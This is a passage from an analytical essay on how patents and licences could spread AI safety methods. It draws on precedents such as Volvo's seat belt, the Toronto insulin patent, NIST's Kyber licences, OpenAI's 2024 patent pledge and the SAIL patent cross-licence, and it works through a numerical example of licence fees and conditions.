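The best-known free licence for a safety invention is Volvo's for the three-point seat belt, which crosses both the chest and the lap. Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, designed the belt. Volvo put it in cars from 1959, patented it and let other manufacturers use it free. A reputation for safety helped Volvo sell cars, so the design could pay for itself without licence fees.

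The free licence did not get many people to wear belts. American rules required shoulder belts in the front of new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore a belt. Use rose after states began to fine people for not wearing them. The licence did remove one argument against requiring belts in new cars, because no manufacturer could complain that a competitor would profit from the requirement. SawStop, by contrast, promised to give up one patent only when a rule took effect, so its patents remained an argument against the rule.

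The University of Toronto patented insulin for reasons closer to those behind the proposal for safety methods. After its researchers learned in the early 1920s to extract insulin from animal pancreases, three of the discoverers transferred their rights to the university for a dollar each. They told its president that a patent would stop anyone else from obtaining one and gaining a profitable monopoly.

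The university used the patent to set terms for manufacturers. They had to submit batches for testing, because insulin of the wrong strength could kill. Eli Lilly, the first American company to make insulin on a large scale, received a year's head start and in return had to share its improvements. Lilly then tried to patent a better way of purifying insulin, and the university got it to share that as well.

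These licences were not wholly free, as the university collected royalties from manufacturers and spent them on research. The insulin patent therefore helped to pay for research without leaving a single company in control. The price of insulin still depended on how the licensees behaved, and in 1941 the American government prosecuted three of them, including Lilly, for price fixing.

A developer could copy the testing condition by, for example, licensing a filter only to companies whose version withstood a fixed number of hours of attempted attacks. But Toronto's staff could measure a batch's strength simply by injecting rabbits, and nobody has a comparable test of whether a training method has given a model the right aims. Toronto also controlled the only practical treatment for severe diabetes, so manufacturers had to accept its terms, whereas developers can avoid a filter's license terms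 by building a different one.

### Free use of an encryption standard

A public body can also negotiate a free licence for everyone. In July 2022 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards, chose a method called Kyber. It protects data against future quantum computers, which could break RSA. French research institutions and the mathematician Jintai Ding held patents that might have covered parts of Kyber. NIST said it might choose a rival method, NTRU, if it had no agreements by the end of the year. It announced licences from both owners that November.

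Anyone can now use the standard without paying the patent owners. The permission covers the method as NIST published it, so an engineer who changes the method may need to check the patents again. NIST could bargain because it had an alternative. The owners also knew that engineers might avoid a patented method altogether, as they had avoided OCB.

A government could go further and pay for a free licence to a safety method. In the ten-developer example, fees bring the inventor $79m over four years, on top of the value of its own use. If the government paid the inventor that sum instead, the inventor would have the same reason to do the research as with an ordinary patent. The four excluded developers could also use the method, adding $95m of value. As with Arditti's tailored patent terms, the government could not rely on the inventor's own figures.

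### The Eco-Patent Commons

In 2008, IBM, Nokia, Sony and Pitney Bowes started the Eco-Patent Commons, a scheme for licensing environmental technology for free. They promised not to enforce chosen patents against anyone who used the inventions to help the environment, unless that user sued them first. By the time the scheme closed in 2016, 13 companies had pledged 248 patents.

The economists Bronwyn Hall and Christian Helmers compared the pledged patents with the same companies' other patents and with other patents in the same technologies. They measured how far each invention had spread by its citations in later patents, and found no discernible effect from making the patents free. Citations don't capture engineers who use a design without patenting anything, so the free licences may have had benefits that the study could not detect. The scheme did not track who used the patents, so its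 members had no better data.

This seems to conflict with Galasso and Schankerman's finding that citations rose by about half after judges struck patents down. The results probably differ because the studies covered different patents. The patents in the court cases were unusually valuable, whereas the pledging companies chose what to give away and do not seem to have picked their best. A pledge also provides no technical help, which adopters may need more than legal permission. On this evidence, a free licence for a safety method would speed its spread only if the patent would otherwise have kept someone from using it.

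### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI's founders wrote in a 2015 blog post, quoted by Mondaq, that any patents they obtained would be "shared with the world". In October 2024 OpenAI made a narrower promise. According to *Our approach to patents* (2025), the company will use its patents only defensively as long as the other party does not threaten or sue it, help others do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

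The last exception could cover almost any competitor. The law firm MBHB argues in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) that taking OpenAI's customers, or even criticising the company, might count as harm. It adds that OpenAI can change the pledge whenever it likes, and that the pledge would probably not bind a buyer of the patents. The firm also says the pledge would give an accused company no defence in court. That seems too strong, because American judges can stop a patent owner from suing someone who reasonably relied on its promise. But this protection may not last long. Moderna pledged in 2020 not to enforce its Covid vaccine patents during the pandemic, narrowed the pledge in March 2022 and sued Pfizer and BioNTech that August.

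Crouch (2024) suspects that OpenAI's pledge is mainly public relations, and compares it to Tesla's 2014 pledge, which also left many questions open. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) thought instead that OpenAI might be preparing for lawsuits from competitors and from companies that make their money by enforcing patents. The law professor Shubha Ghosh points out in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge* that the pledge leaves OpenAI free to enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts.

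OpenAI gave up little by its pledge in 2024, when MBHB found only 11 American patents in its name. PatentVest found that it now has many more, mostly on product features. OpenAI has also applied for a patent on its classifier for harmful text. A rival could copy the classifier today and trust the pledge that OpenAI would not sue. But if the rival's product did well, OpenAI could say that the rival was harming it and that the pledge no longer applied. A developer that wanted to build its safety system around the method would be better off with a signed licence.

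### The Shared AI License Foundation

Calvin and Leung (2020) thought developers might continue their truce over patents, start suing one another, or pool their patents to avoid lawsuits. Several companies have since chosen a form of pooling. The Shared AI License Foundation (2026) said in its launch announcement that, with so much money going into AI, thousands of patents will end up with scattered owners, including some companies that exist to enforce patents.

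The foundation, known as SAIL, runs a cross-licence for foundation models, which are general models that companies can adapt to many tasks without fully retraining them. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech founded it in April 2026. eBay and TD Bank joined as observers on its board, and the payments company Block and the design-software company Figma joined as ordinary members. Canon and Fujitsu joined later, and SAIL had 11 members that November, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026). Membership costs $25,000 a year, and start-ups may get a discount.

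SAIL's published totals overstate the size of its patent pool. It announced 33,000 patent families at launch, and Canon's arrival raised the total to more than 62,000, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Defensive IP*. These totals appear to count everything that members have filed or bought since 2019. *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) cites a LexisNexis estimate that only about 4% of IBM's patents and 3% of Microsoft's would qualify for the licence. IBM would supply 60% of the qualifying patents, Microsoft 32% and Anthropic 0.3%. Anthropic therefore gains access to roughly 300 times as many patents as it contributes, which may help explain why it was a founder despite having so few.

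#### The exchange and the exit

Each SAIL member gives the others a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use its patents on covered technology and drops claims over past use. This licence is permanent, so it continues after the member leaves and binds anyone who later buys the patents. A member that leaves normally loses its own licence to the others' patents. However, according to Mondaq's *SAIL Membership Agreement Explained*, a member that has paid for at least three years and leaves by choice keeps its rights to patents that others had filed by then. If a company outside SAIL buys a member and doesn't join within six months, the member loses its licence, unless the buyer is a financial investor.

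The one-sided exit stops a member from collecting the benefits and then leaving to sue the others. It also weakens companies that buy patents to sue, since any SAIL patent they buy already carries the free licence. Members of the Open Invention Network, a similar scheme for the Linux operating system and the model for SAIL, can leave more easily. With 30 days' notice, a member can exclude both sides' later patents from the exchange.

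SAIL members may still sue one another. But a member can lose its licence after 30 days' notice if it sues another member over covered technology, or challenges the validity of another's licensed patent without having been accused first. The licence it granted to others continues. This discourages members from challenging one another's weak patents, so outsiders may have to deal with those patents alone. SAIL also doesn't help pay for a member's legal defence.

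#### Safety software

The agreement covers safety methods. Section 6.5(b) extends the licence from the models to software and services that companies have designed, or substantially modified, mainly for purposes such as training and adapting models, testing and monitoring them, connecting them to other software, and providing "safety mechanisms, capability controls, or oversight capabilities". Anthropic's conversation filter would very likely qualify. A general security scanner that also checks a chatbot's output probably would not, because that is not its main purpose. The licence excludes hardware, user interfaces, end-user applications and versions of a model built for one field, so it does not cover a safety device in a chip and may not cover a check that a bank adds to its own chatbot.

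Later versions of a method can fall under the licence too. Suppose a member patented a filter, left SAIL, and then applied for a patent on a second filter as a continuation of the first. Companies that were members when it left could use the covered parts of both. The former member could avoid this by filing a separate application with no link to the first, but the published application for the first filter might then count as earlier work and make the second seem too obvious to patent.

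Joining SAIL can reduce what an inventor earns from a safety patent. In the ten-developer example, suppose the inventor belongs to SAIL along with the developers that value the method at $8m and $6m a year, which can then use it free. The inventor's most profitable fee for the other seven is $4m a year, which four of them will pay, so it earns $16m a year in fees instead of $25m. The highest development cost that the patent can cover falls from $111m to $82m. The lower fee brings in one more developer, so seven use the method instead of six. If all ten joined, the inventor would earn only the $32m from its own use.

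### Who stays outside and what members keep

OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI were not among SAIL's founding members, and neither of the two later members is one of them. A SAIL member can license outsiders with or without a fee, or refuse. So if Anthropic patented a safety method, Meta and Microsoft could use it for free, but three of Anthropic's closest competitors could be refused a license. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution suggested to MLex that several top companies want to keep their own tools because their businesses are doing well.

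Chinese developers may not be able to join. Linda Biel, who manages SAIL for the firm that runs it, said SAIL had not ruled them out but did not want to admit companies with a history of ignoring others' rights. Companies on certain American government blacklists cannot join. These rules make sense for a group that wants to avoid lawsuits, but they are a weakness in preventing external harm, because a careless developer outside the group can hurt people as easily as one inside it.

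A small safety company faces a harder choice. If it owns no patents and wants to build tools around other companies' models, joining SAIL removes some legal risk for a modest fee. If it hopes to sell licences for its method, joining would give the method free to Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and IBM, which might have been its best customers. Similarly, according to The Legal 500, the agreement suits owners who hold AI patents for defence better than those who expect revenue from them. SAIL could therefore discourage the inventors who rely most on patents in the ten-developer example.

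Members do not have to share their models, data or trade secrets, since that would mean giving up the knowledge itself and trusting every recipient to guard it. A patent is already public, so its owner gives up only the right to sue. Calvin and Leung add that competition authorities may object if rivals coordinate too closely.

For alignment research, this is a large gap, because so much of it is easy to keep secret. If Anthropic knew a better way to train a model to be honest and kept it secret, SAIL membership would not oblige it to tell Meta. If Anthropic published the method without a patent, Meta could use it whether or not either company belonged to SAIL. The agreement matters only for methods that members have patented, and they appear to have patented few alignment methods.

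The licence also covers one company at a time. Members can't pass it on, as CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) explains. A business that buys access to a member's model may have some protection, because American patent owners generally lose their rights over an item once a licensee has sold it. The Legal 500 warns customers not to count on this protection for a model they use over the internet, or for changes they make to a model.

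### A licence that requires safety

Calvin and Leung suggested that a patent pool could admit only companies that agreed to shared ethical standards, or refuse to license its patents to makers of autonomous weapons. SAIL did not adopt this idea. Its agreement lists the only grounds for ending a membership or suspending a licence, such as non-payment or suing another member, and Mondaq's account of them does not mention careless development.

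Vendrov and Kozak, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, propose putting safety conditions in the licence itself. They take the idea from the GNU General Public License (GPL), which many free programs use. Anyone may copy and change a GPL program, but whoever distributes software containing its code must release that software on the same terms, so the terms spread from program to program. Vendrov and Kozak would replace the duty to share code with a duty to follow safety practices. AI researchers constantly build on one another's code and models, so if most of that work carried the licence, the developer of the first very powerful AI system might already have to comply.

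The licence would contain broad principles and specific duties that a court could enforce. It might let later versions override earlier ones, since researchers have not yet invented many of the safety measures it should require. Vendrov and Kozak concede that this clause could deter companies from adopting the licence. They suggest that a committee of respected people in AI safety could judge violations, perhaps with an automated test, with courts as a last resort. If a violation were serious, participants might stop publishing work that builds on the licensed code.

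One objection in the comments is that large companies avoid GPL software and write their own versions instead. A company like Google has so many engineers that few pieces of code would be good enough to make it accept the conditions. Vendrov and Kozak reply that the GPL threatens a company's whole business model because it forbids keeping the combined software private, whereas most safety conditions would add only a small cost. But a company may still refuse the conditions if rewriting the code would cost even less.

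The GPL relies on copyright, which protects the code as written but lets anyone program the underlying method again. A patent could help because it covers the method, so a developer that rewrote the code would still need the licence. It would therefore also suit a method that is simple to describe, such as inoculation prompting, better than copyright does. But patents would bring back the problem of detecting what rivals do in private training runs, and developers might not admit to using a method if that meant accepting an audit.

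A second objection is that nobody could write the license conditions clearly enough for a company's lawyer to tell whether the company was complying. "Train the model safely" is too vague, while a precise rule, such as passing a named test, may soon go out of date or be easy to meet with an unsafe model.

Like fees, licence conditions exclude some users. Suppose the method in the ten-developer example were free to anyone who paid for an outside safety audit costing $3.5m a year, and the inventor already had one. The six other developers that value the method at $4m or more would accept, and three would do without it. Compared with an unconditional free licence, society would lose $21m a year because those three stop using the method, and another $21m on the audits. The condition is therefore worthwhile only if each of the six audits prevents at least $7m of harm a year, more than the $5m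 that the method itself prevents. The licence would not bind the developers that refused it, which would also be the ones that valued safety least.
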